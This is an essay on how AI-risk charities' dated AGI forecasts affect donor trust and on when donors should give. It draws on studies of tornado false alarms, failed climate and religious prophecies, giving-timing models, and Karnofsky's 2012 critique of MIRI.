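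Habryka also attributed Valentine's wrong impression partly to the far greater coverage that very short forecasts receive compared with longer ones. He expected many people to conclude that the community had confidently predicted AGI within a few years, with conflict to follow over who had been wrong. He thought some of the extra attention was reasonable, because a danger that might come soon calls for action now. Another commenter replied that short forecasts spread for reasons that have little to do with strategy, so nobody should assume they get the right amount of attention.

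An "AI 2027" co-author pointed out that a footnote on the scenario's front page had given the authors' longer median dates. The footnote was honest, but few people will remember it in 2028. Valentine doubted that most people can use a figure like 10 per cent, and thought they round it down to "It's not going to happen" or up to "It's guaranteed to happen". If Valentine is right, the calculation with 59 and 14 per cent describes an ideal donor, and many real donors will treat every dated warning as a promise.

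Habryka's objection was right in 2025 but has weakened since. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI better than the best human researchers is likely to arrive in 2027, so some prominent forecasts can be tested in January 2028. But Valentine's own condition will probably not be met, because AI at the end of 2026 is already very different from AI in mid-2025. A donor who likes the idea of a 2028 review would do better to write down now which named forecasts she is relying on, and check those.

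Another reply in the same discussion argued that if 2028 looks like 2025, that is evidence that AGI is further away, but not much evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be. A donor who loses trust in a charity's dates need not lose as much trust in its account of the danger. She should probably trust that account a little less, though, since the same people's judgement produced both.

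### When the tornado doesn't come

The best evidence on how people treat a source that has been wrong comes from weather warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters have long feared that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015) telephoned 804 people after 17 storms and warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have acted, with about 18 per cent lower odds for every 10 extra percentage points. Yet people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, and their ratings didn't predict whether they acted. Trainor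 and colleagues urged caution about the result, and only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no cry wolf effect for tornado warnings. They ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, which have the most tornado deaths. False alarms averaged about 87 per cent of warnings in respondents' counties, but respondents put the share at 39 per cent. The true share did not predict whether they had taken protective action. After a false alarm, respondents mainly felt relieved and grateful, and were no angrier than during the warning. Fifty-eight per cent said they would then be more likely to listen to future warnings, though 44 per cent said they would also be more critical of them. The answers were self-reported in a paid survey, and most of the counties had such high false alarm rates that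 a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

Two other kinds of study suggest the effect is real. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes would cause 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They couldn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings, but casualty counts don't depend on anyone's memory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn controlled the number of false alarms in an experiment. Participants used a forecast and the advice of a decision aid to choose each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability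 Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study, with 354 participants, found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, and that warnings worked best when they included a probability.

False alarms probably do reduce trust somewhat, but people keep listening to tornado warnings even though about three in four are wrong. This is only limited reassurance for a charity. The weather service doesn't ask for donations, going down to a basement takes a few minutes, and enough warnings come true that everybody knows tornadoes are real. Warnings of AI catastrophe have no such record, and a donor can't get back the $50 she gave because of a predicted date.

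Trainor and colleagues' question about what "false alarm" means may apply better to AI risk appeals. About 41 per cent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning with no good reason behind it, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. An AI risk charity that misses a date will want donors to see its warning as reasonable, but it has a financial interest in alarm, and critics like Silva already suspect it of lying. Its case will be stronger if its original appeal gave the odds.

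A charity can also lose trust by failing to warn. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues studied both kinds of error in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015). According to Lim and colleagues' summary, people trusted the weather service less after false alarms and also after tornadoes that came without a warning. If AGI arrives in 2028 and causes a disaster, a charity that privately expected it but wrote of "some risk in the coming decades" would lose trust for not saying so.

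### Forty-eight expired apocalypses

Climate campaigners have made dated predictions of catastrophe for longer than AI campaigners. Rode and Fischbeck reviewed such predictions in *Apocalypse now?* (2021). *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) puts the number they reviewed at 79, the earliest from 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong, though many had been stated with no uncertainty about the date.

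The record shows 48 misses out of 48 partly because nobody would be around to record a truly apocalyptic forecast that came true. As Rode told Labroots (2021), such forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". So a donor can't learn much about the chance of human extinction from the fact that every past prediction of it has failed. She can learn more from predictions that leave survivors whether or not they come true, such as when AI will pass a certain test. Rode advised climate scientists to build trust in this way, by first showing that they can get small, near-term predictions right. Lifland and Kokotajlo did something similar when they graded their own predictions for 2025.

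Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts which mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, so the public mostly saw the bolder predictions. This fits what Habryka said about AI timelines and supports the idea that audiences remember the date but not the odds. A charity that writes "15 per cent by 2028" should expect fewer people to share its appeal than one that says "AGI by 2028".

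These predictions are closer in content to AI warnings than tornado warnings are. But Rode and Fischbeck measured the number and reach of the forecasts, not their effect on trust or donations. Rode's view that repeated failures can undermine faith in the underlying science is plausible, but it is an inference. Climate groups kept raising money through those 50 years, and some of their donors may never have noticed that a date had passed.

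### The flood of December 1954

For almost 70 years, a famous story suggested that a failed prophecy might make believers more committed. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with paid observers, all posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, the group decided that its goodness had persuaded God to call off the disaster, and began eagerly recruiting. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people may relieve by defending the belief they have sacrificed most for.

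Some critics of AI risk groups would find the *When Prophecy Fails* story useful, since it predicts that missed dates will make the groups louder. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from newly unsealed papers that the story is false. According to Kelly, Martin's group was already recruiting before the date. Soon afterwards it gave up its belief and dissolved, and Martin recanted. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered by fabricating psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* covered the reaction, and not everyone in it agreed that Kelly had overturned the older theory.

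Other studies of failed prophecy mostly agree with Kelly's. An apocalyptic Pentecostal group studied in 1962 didn't turn to recruiting after its date passed. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost members, conviction and enthusiasm, and two studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed dates. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023) argues that scholars underestimated the damage because surviving groups are easier to find and study than dead ones. One influential review had used five groups as examples of survival, but two had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify the fate of a fourth.

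All this concerns people who had arranged their lives around a prophecy. One of Martin's closest followers lost his job as a doctor shortly before the date. A donor who has given $50 has far less reason to defend her belief and can leave by ignoring the next email. If even devoted groups tend to shrink after a missed date, casual donors are unlikely to become more committed. Cognitive dissonance seems more likely among staff who have built careers on short timelines, or donors who have given a large part of their savings. But unlike Martin, who had promised the flood, someone who gave AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 has nothing to recant if it doesn't.

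### One group's claim, everybody's reputation

Donors don't always remember who said what. A contributor to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) wrote that 2028 was the most likely year for humanity to lose control of the Earth. MIRI labels the series as the views of individual authors, and the most likely year can still have a fairly low probability. If that doesn't happen, a donor in 2029 may remember only that "MIRI said 2028", or that "the AI people" did, and trust PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety less as a result.

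If donors blame the whole field when one charity's predicted date passes, each charity has only a weak incentive to be careful. Suppose ten charities share the same donors, and one raises an extra $20,000 by writing that AGI will be here by 2028. The date passes without AGI, and disappointed donors give the ten groups $100,000 less in total. If the loss falls evenly, the charity that made the claim loses $10,000 and is still $10,000 ahead, while the other nine lose $90,000 between them for a claim they never made. These figures are invented, and no study has measured such a spillover among AI risk groups. The incentive to be careful is even weaker for a group that doesn't expect to be raising money in 2029.

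The other groups can protect themselves by objecting when the claim is made rather than after it fails. If nine charities had said publicly in 2026 that "will be here by 2028" overstated the evidence, a donor would have good reason to judge them separately from the group that made the claim. But few groups will enjoy criticising an ally in public, and a hostile critic would quote the dispute.

### Warnings without dates

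A charity can avoid missing dates by never giving any, as MIRI does with its central claim. In the trust calculation, a donor who began at 60 per cent stays there, because nothing can count as a miss.

A charity that sets no dates loses the chance to gain trust from a correct prediction. The forecaster who said 50 per cent and was right rose to 94 per cent, but after ten years the charity's donors know no more about its judgement than they did at the start. Valentine complained that so few of the community's predictions could be checked soon, and thought that waiting a decade for a test would mean a great deal of pointless suffering if the fear proved wrong.

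A charity that refuses to give a date may still be honest, since someone can have good reasons to think superintelligence would be deadly without knowing when it will come. The refusal is harder to excuse if the appeal also says time is running out, because that implies a date. Such a charity could give a wide range, such as "probably between 2028 and 2050", or name developments it expects to see first. One commenter on Valentine's post listed developments that would make him more optimistic before superintelligence arrived, including a slowdown in the invention of better training methods even as AI coding tools spread. So far events have gone against that hope, since METR found progress at Anthropic speeding up, but it was a real test that didn't require waiting for superintelligence.

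### Warnings that worked

If campaigners persuade governments to slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, the result will look much like a false alarm. For example, companies and governments spent years fixing the millennium bug, which might have caused software to fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were the reason. Valentine's parents counted the bug among the scares that came to nothing. Valentine saw the same difficulty in "AI 2027", whose authors might say in 2028 that the scenario didn't happen because so many people had read it.

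A donor can allow for the effect of preventive action when she calculates her trust. Suppose the forecaster gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2027 if nobody intervened, and governments then passed rules that halved it to 25 per cent. If AGI doesn't arrive, her trust falls to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.38), or 54 per cent, instead of 44 per cent. This removes about two-thirds of the loss, but she should only make the allowance if the rules exist and plausibly had that effect. Otherwise she could accept an excuse like that of Dorothy Martin's followers, who said the predicted flood had stayed away because of them.

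The wording of a warning can help preserve trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcanoes, notes that people stop complying most readily when they hear alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. It cites the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano. The expected eruption didn't follow, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified, while the failure to warn people before the 2019 Whakaari eruption drew lasting criticism. Volcanologists could point to instruments that had shown a raised risk at the time.

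An AI risk charity will rarely have evidence that clear, so it needs to commit to a forecast in advance. In 2026 it could write: "We think there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if companies carry on as they are. If governments cap the computing power used in training, we would say 15 per cent." If 2028 ends without AGI, donors can check whether governments imposed the cap. If they didn't, the charity has to explain why the AGI it gave a 30 per cent chance didn't arrive.

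## Whether a short timeline is a reason to give now

Suppose a charity's appeal is honest, its forecaster has a good record, and AGI is likely within a few years. The case for donating to that charity today still depends on two claims: that a gift made now will do more good than the same gift made later, and that this charity will use it better than another would. A short timeline is evidence for the first claim. It is only weak evidence for the second, because the timeline is the same for every charity, though it gives some advantage to groups whose work produces results quickly.

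### Give now or wait a year?

Take a donor who can give $100 to an AI risk charity today, or invest it and give the proceeds next year. Her choice depends on three numbers:

- h, the probability that the chance to help closes in any one year, for instance because AGI arrives.
- r, the yearly return on invested money.
- d, the number of years before a gift becomes useful work, for instance while the charity hires and trains a researcher.

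A gift made today does good only if the opportunity is still open d years from now. If the opportunity has a probability h of closing each year, the probability that it is still open then is (1 − h)^d. If money grows at a yearly rate r, a gift made next year is (1 + r) times as large, but the opportunity must stay open for one more year, so the gift's expected value is (1 + r)(1 − h)^(d+1). The ratio of the later gift's value to today's is (1 + r)(1 − h), and giving now is better if this ratio is below 1.

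If a donor's money would grow at 7 per cent a year, a common assumption for shares, she should give now if the opportunity has more than about a 6.5 per cent chance of closing each year. Money growing at 7 per cent doubles in about ten years, and an opportunity with a 6.5 per cent chance of closing each year has about even odds of being gone by then. So, on this model, a donor should give now if she thinks the opportunity will probably close within a decade.

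| Yearly chance of closing | In time, if work takes 6 months | In time, if work takes 2 years | In time, if work takes 5 years | Effect of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 90% | 77% | Gains 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 81% | 59% | Loses 4% |
| 30% | 84% | 49% | 17% | Loses 25% |

If AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving each year, waiting to give is a mistake. But a gift made now has only a 49 per cent chance of taking effect in time if the work takes two years, and a 17 per cent chance if it takes five. A short timeline favours giving sooner, but it also reduces what slow work can achieve. A charity that expects AGI within two years and wants money for a five-year research programme should explain what donors would get if its forecast is right.

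The yearly chance may also change over time, which affects what a donor should fund first. The invented forecaster from earlier gives a 95 per cent chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027, 85 per cent by the end of 2028 and 74 per cent by the end of 2029. Suppose donations can no longer help once AGI arrives. At the end of 2026, $100 for work that takes effect at once is worth $100, while waiting a year makes it worth 0.95 × $107, or about $102. For work that takes two years, giving now is worth $85 and waiting a year is worth 0.74 × $107, or about $79. A donor who trusts this forecaster should fund the slow work now and can wait to fund the quick work.

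Setting h at AGI's arrival is a simplification. A chance to pass a law may end years before AGI arrives, and researchers may still have useful work to do afterward if AI then improves slowly.

### How fast should the whole field spend?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered the same question for work instead of money. He called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant dangers poorly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have done the work anyway. He also gave reasons to start early. Correcting a movement's direction, training people and recruiting supporters all bring benefits for longer if done sooner, and some research has to be done in sequence.

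Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while recruitment could be worth ten times as much. But he relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If AGI may be only a few years away, both of his main reasons for postponing research are weaker, because people can see the problem more clearly and recruitment has less time to pay off.

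Later models estimate how quickly donors should spend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* considers philanthropists who divide their money between AI safety research and investments. In its model, the best policy is to start spending about 3 per cent of capital a year within a few decades of the median date for AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports that the best rate in this model doesn't exceed 5 per cent a year, even with an aggressive timeline.

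*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows, extra spending brings diminishing returns, and the funder tries to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. The best spending rate for the 2020s ranged from about 5 to 35 per cent of capital a year, compared with at most 3 per cent in practice. It was highest under the assumptions that AGI would arrive around 2030 and be hard to make safe.

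One likely reason for the disagreement is that money left over after AGI arrives has value in the earlier model but not in Cook and Corlouer's. This difference can change the result of the one-year calculation. With h at 30 per cent and a two-year delay, $100 given now is worth $49 and $100 held for a year is worth about $37. But if the chance closes during that year and the donor can give her $107 to another cause that does 40 per cent as much good per dollar as AI safety work finished in time, this adds 0.30 × $107 × 0.40, or about $13, to the value of waiting, which makes it about equal to giving now. The leftover money adds nothing if the chance closes because everyone is dead.

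Cook and Corlouer's figures are also less solid than they look. Their model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". They did find that short timelines raised the best spending rate under most of their assumptions. But if success is unlikely without much more preparation, the funder may do better to save in case AGI comes late.

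An estimate published on 24 October 2022 put the wealth of donors linked to effective altruism at $32.3 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of that, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month. Saved money can lose its value as well as grow, which is another reason to spend sooner. The same risk applies to pledges that depend on Anthropic's share price.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, and an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years after he wrote. He reckoned that writing a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that the project keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value because there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. That chance is about 4.4 per cent a year, which is below the 6.5 per cent threshold, so a donor with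 Ord's forecast and a 7 per cent return would do slightly better to wait. Ord doesn't make that argument. He thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of early work, and he advises people to hedge against AI coming soon without betting everything on it. He also wrote before several well-known forecasters moved their dates much closer in November 2026.

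### Learning, hiring and richer donors

The one-year model assumes that a donor knows as much today as she will next year. Suppose instead that she is choosing between two charities, only one of which does useful work, and can't tell which one. A gift to either now has half its value on average, so with h at 30 per cent and a two-year delay, $100 is worth about $25. If waiting a year would show her which charity works, $100 would be worth $37, so she should wait even with a very short timeline.

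Donors rarely learn much about AI risk charities by waiting a year, because the charities get so little feedback on whether their work succeeds. A donor can learn much of what there is to find out in weeks, by reading a charity's accounts, asking what it would do with more money and looking up other groups. A delay that short loses little of a gift's value, even on very short forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is roughly 3 to 8 per cent a month. A donor who spends January comparing charities would therefore lose a few per cent of her gift's value. That is much less than Gates's "weeks, not months" implies, and choosing a charity that is twice as good would make up for it many times over.

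Charities also need time to hire people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors call rough, compares futures in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, a shortage of skilled people will probably limit safety work more than a shortage of money, because groups can't train newcomers in time. The note concludes that if AGI comes soon, experienced people who can start work now have the most influence over the risk of an AI takeover, while funders have more influence if it comes somewhat later.

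This advice is mainly about tens of billions of dollars, and any charity can absorb $50. But if large funders have more money than they can usefully spend, a small gift to a group they already support may only reduce their own giving by the same amount. The anonymous donor who gave the rest of the money MIRI needed to reach its target in January 2026 might have given less if other people had given more in December.

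The prospect of new wealthy donors can also be a reason to give sooner. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) considered dipping into his savings to give more that year. He did so because he expected Anthropic staff with views like his to become rich and thought his money would go further before they started donating, not because he was worried about the date of AGI.

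Kaufman imagined that he had $200,000 and that others would give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he has already decided to give half of his money now, the other $100,000 would raise this year's total by 9 per cent or next year's by 1 per cent. If each extra 1 per cent does the same amount of good, that money would have to grow about ninefold in a year to make waiting worthwhile. A 30 per cent yearly chance that the window for useful giving closes, by comparison, makes giving now only a third better than waiting. For a donor in Kaufman's position, the timing of other people's donations can therefore matter far more than the timing of AGI.

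Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. He also acknowledged that Anthropic could fail or that its staff might support other causes. When he wrote, a prediction market put Anthropic's median listing date at June 2027, and people were talking of a $300 billion valuation. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at five times that valuation. Transformer reports that the company had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. But many of them can't sell most of their holdings until spring, so donors still have a few months to act on Kaufman's argument.

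The new money won't reach every group equally. A comment under the forum copy of *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* predicted that the listing probably wouldn't help groups that want to pause AI, but that a lot of money would soon go to interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models. A donor who favors interpretability therefore has a strong reason to give early, while one who wants a pause has less reason to worry that richer donors will fund the work instead. Rich donors also can't replace small ones in American election campaigns, where the law caps what each person may give to a candidate.

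### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Some people argue that if AI could kill everyone, even a tiny chance of preventing it must be worth $100. Yudkowsky named a thought experiment about this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in a paper of the same name.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet in return for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Multiplying the chance by the offer gives an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands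 over his wallet.

Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to say exactly where. Whether he could ignore all chances below some threshold, such as one in a billion, depends on how he divides up time, because a 1 in 100 risk over a century is only about 1 in 5 billion in any given minute. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page gives voting in an election as an everyday long shot that people don't consider a mugging. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the puzzle harder by removing the magic. A man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it.

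Holden Karnofsky, who later helped run Open Philanthropy, faced the real version in 2012. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He declined to recommend it and raised three main objections:

1. The institute hoped to design an AGI with safe goals. Karnofsky thought that any such AGI would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent.
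2. It ignored the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool, since it suggests a route and lets the driver decide. Karnofsky thought AGI could work the same way and would then be much safer than an agent that acts on its own.
3. Its work would matter only if AI developed in a very specific way. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between safe and unsafe goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

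Karnofsky concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had one, it would increase the risk. He also doubted the organisation itself, because it had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted many criticisms of its past competence but argued that reforming it would be easier than starting a new group. He also replied that companies would build agents because agents are powerful. Even if the first six teams built only tools, he wrote, the seventh could build an agent. He was right about the incentive, since AI companies now sell agents. Karnofsky's doubts about the research look better founded, since MIRI turned away from technical work around 2022.

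Supporters had often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was a bad argument. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky considered a supporter's estimate, which multiplied four probabilities:

- 80 per cent that someone eventually builds advanced AI
- 80 per cent that it kills us if nobody makes it safe
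- 40 per cent that people manage to make it safe
- 30 per cent that the work under way then is the reason they manage it

The result is about 7.7 per cent. Yudkowsky didn't endorse the figures, but he said a chance of that size is an ordinary reason to act, like an internet start-up's odds of success. A critic answered that the last probability was far too generous, because it requires that everyone would die if nobody funded the institute and live if somebody did. Yudkowsky's point shows that AI safety as a whole needn't be a Pascal's mugging, but not that one institute, or one donor's $100, has anything like a 7.7 per cent chance of making the difference.

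Some appeals raise the stakes further by counting everyone who might ever live. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century, for ever. Surviving this century then gives us about five centuries on average, counting this one, because something else is likely to destroy us soon afterwards. If the risk were 1 per cent a century, it would give us about 100. A fundraiser can avoid this problem, but she would have to argue that AGI is a one-off danger and that the world will be much safer afterwards.

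### What a gift changes

Before comparing charities, a donor needs an estimate of how much her money would reduce the risk. Take an invented charity that spends $8 million a year, and count only the 8 billion people alive today:

| Effect of the $8 million on the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $100 |
| Cuts it by 1 in 5 million | 1,600 | $5,000 |
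| Cuts it by 1 in a billion | 8 | $1 million |
| Raises it by 1 in 5 million | 1,600 lost | None saved |

A letter saying that AGI may arrive by 2028 and kill everyone is compatible with all four rows. In the first row, the charity is a far better use of money than almost any other. In the second, it is about as good as the best malaria charities, which save a life for roughly $5,000. In the third, it is a poor choice. In the fourth, giving does harm, as Karnofsky feared.

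The date and the stakes only set an upper limit on how much a donation can reduce the risk. The invented forecaster puts the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2032 and causes extinction at 5 per cent, so nobody can cut that risk by more than 5 percentage points. To find the right row, a donor has to estimate what the money would do. Suppose she thinks the charity's $8 million raises the chance of an international treaty by 1 in 10,000, and that the treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. The money then cuts the risk by 1 in 500,000, at a cost of $500 per life. If the work takes two years and the chance to help shrinks by 30 per cent a year, only 49 per cent of the benefit remains, and the cost rises to about $1,000 per life.

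The donor may be wrong by a factor of 100 at either step, but she can now see her assumptions and ask the charity why it expects its work to make a treaty more likely.

In November 2025, a donor who planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US published the reasoning behind the choice. The donor discussed timing only briefly, arguing that the work had to start now because the world would probably need to halt the most advanced AI development at some point, perhaps soon. Most of the post compared charities. The donor valued PauseAI US's campaigns to get people to write to Congress, which no other group seemed to be running, and had found better evidence than expected that peaceful protests work, though that evidence came from nationwide protests, not small ones. The donor put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent and didn't expect the campaign for a pause to succeed, calling it "a bad plan"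 but less bad than the others.

The post has no estimate of how much $40,000 would reduce the risk, so another donor couldn't use it to decide whether PauseAI US is a better choice than a malaria charity. It does give reasons why someone who has already chosen AI risk might prefer PauseAI US to MIRI, which the donor had also admired for ten years.

Most of that donor's charitable money was already in a donor-advised fund, an account that lets people claim a tax deduction when they pay in and choose the charities later. Karnofsky had recommended such funds in 2012 to people who cared about existential risk but doubted the Singularity Institute. An American donor with a tax deadline on 31 December can pay into one, then take January to decide which group should get the money.
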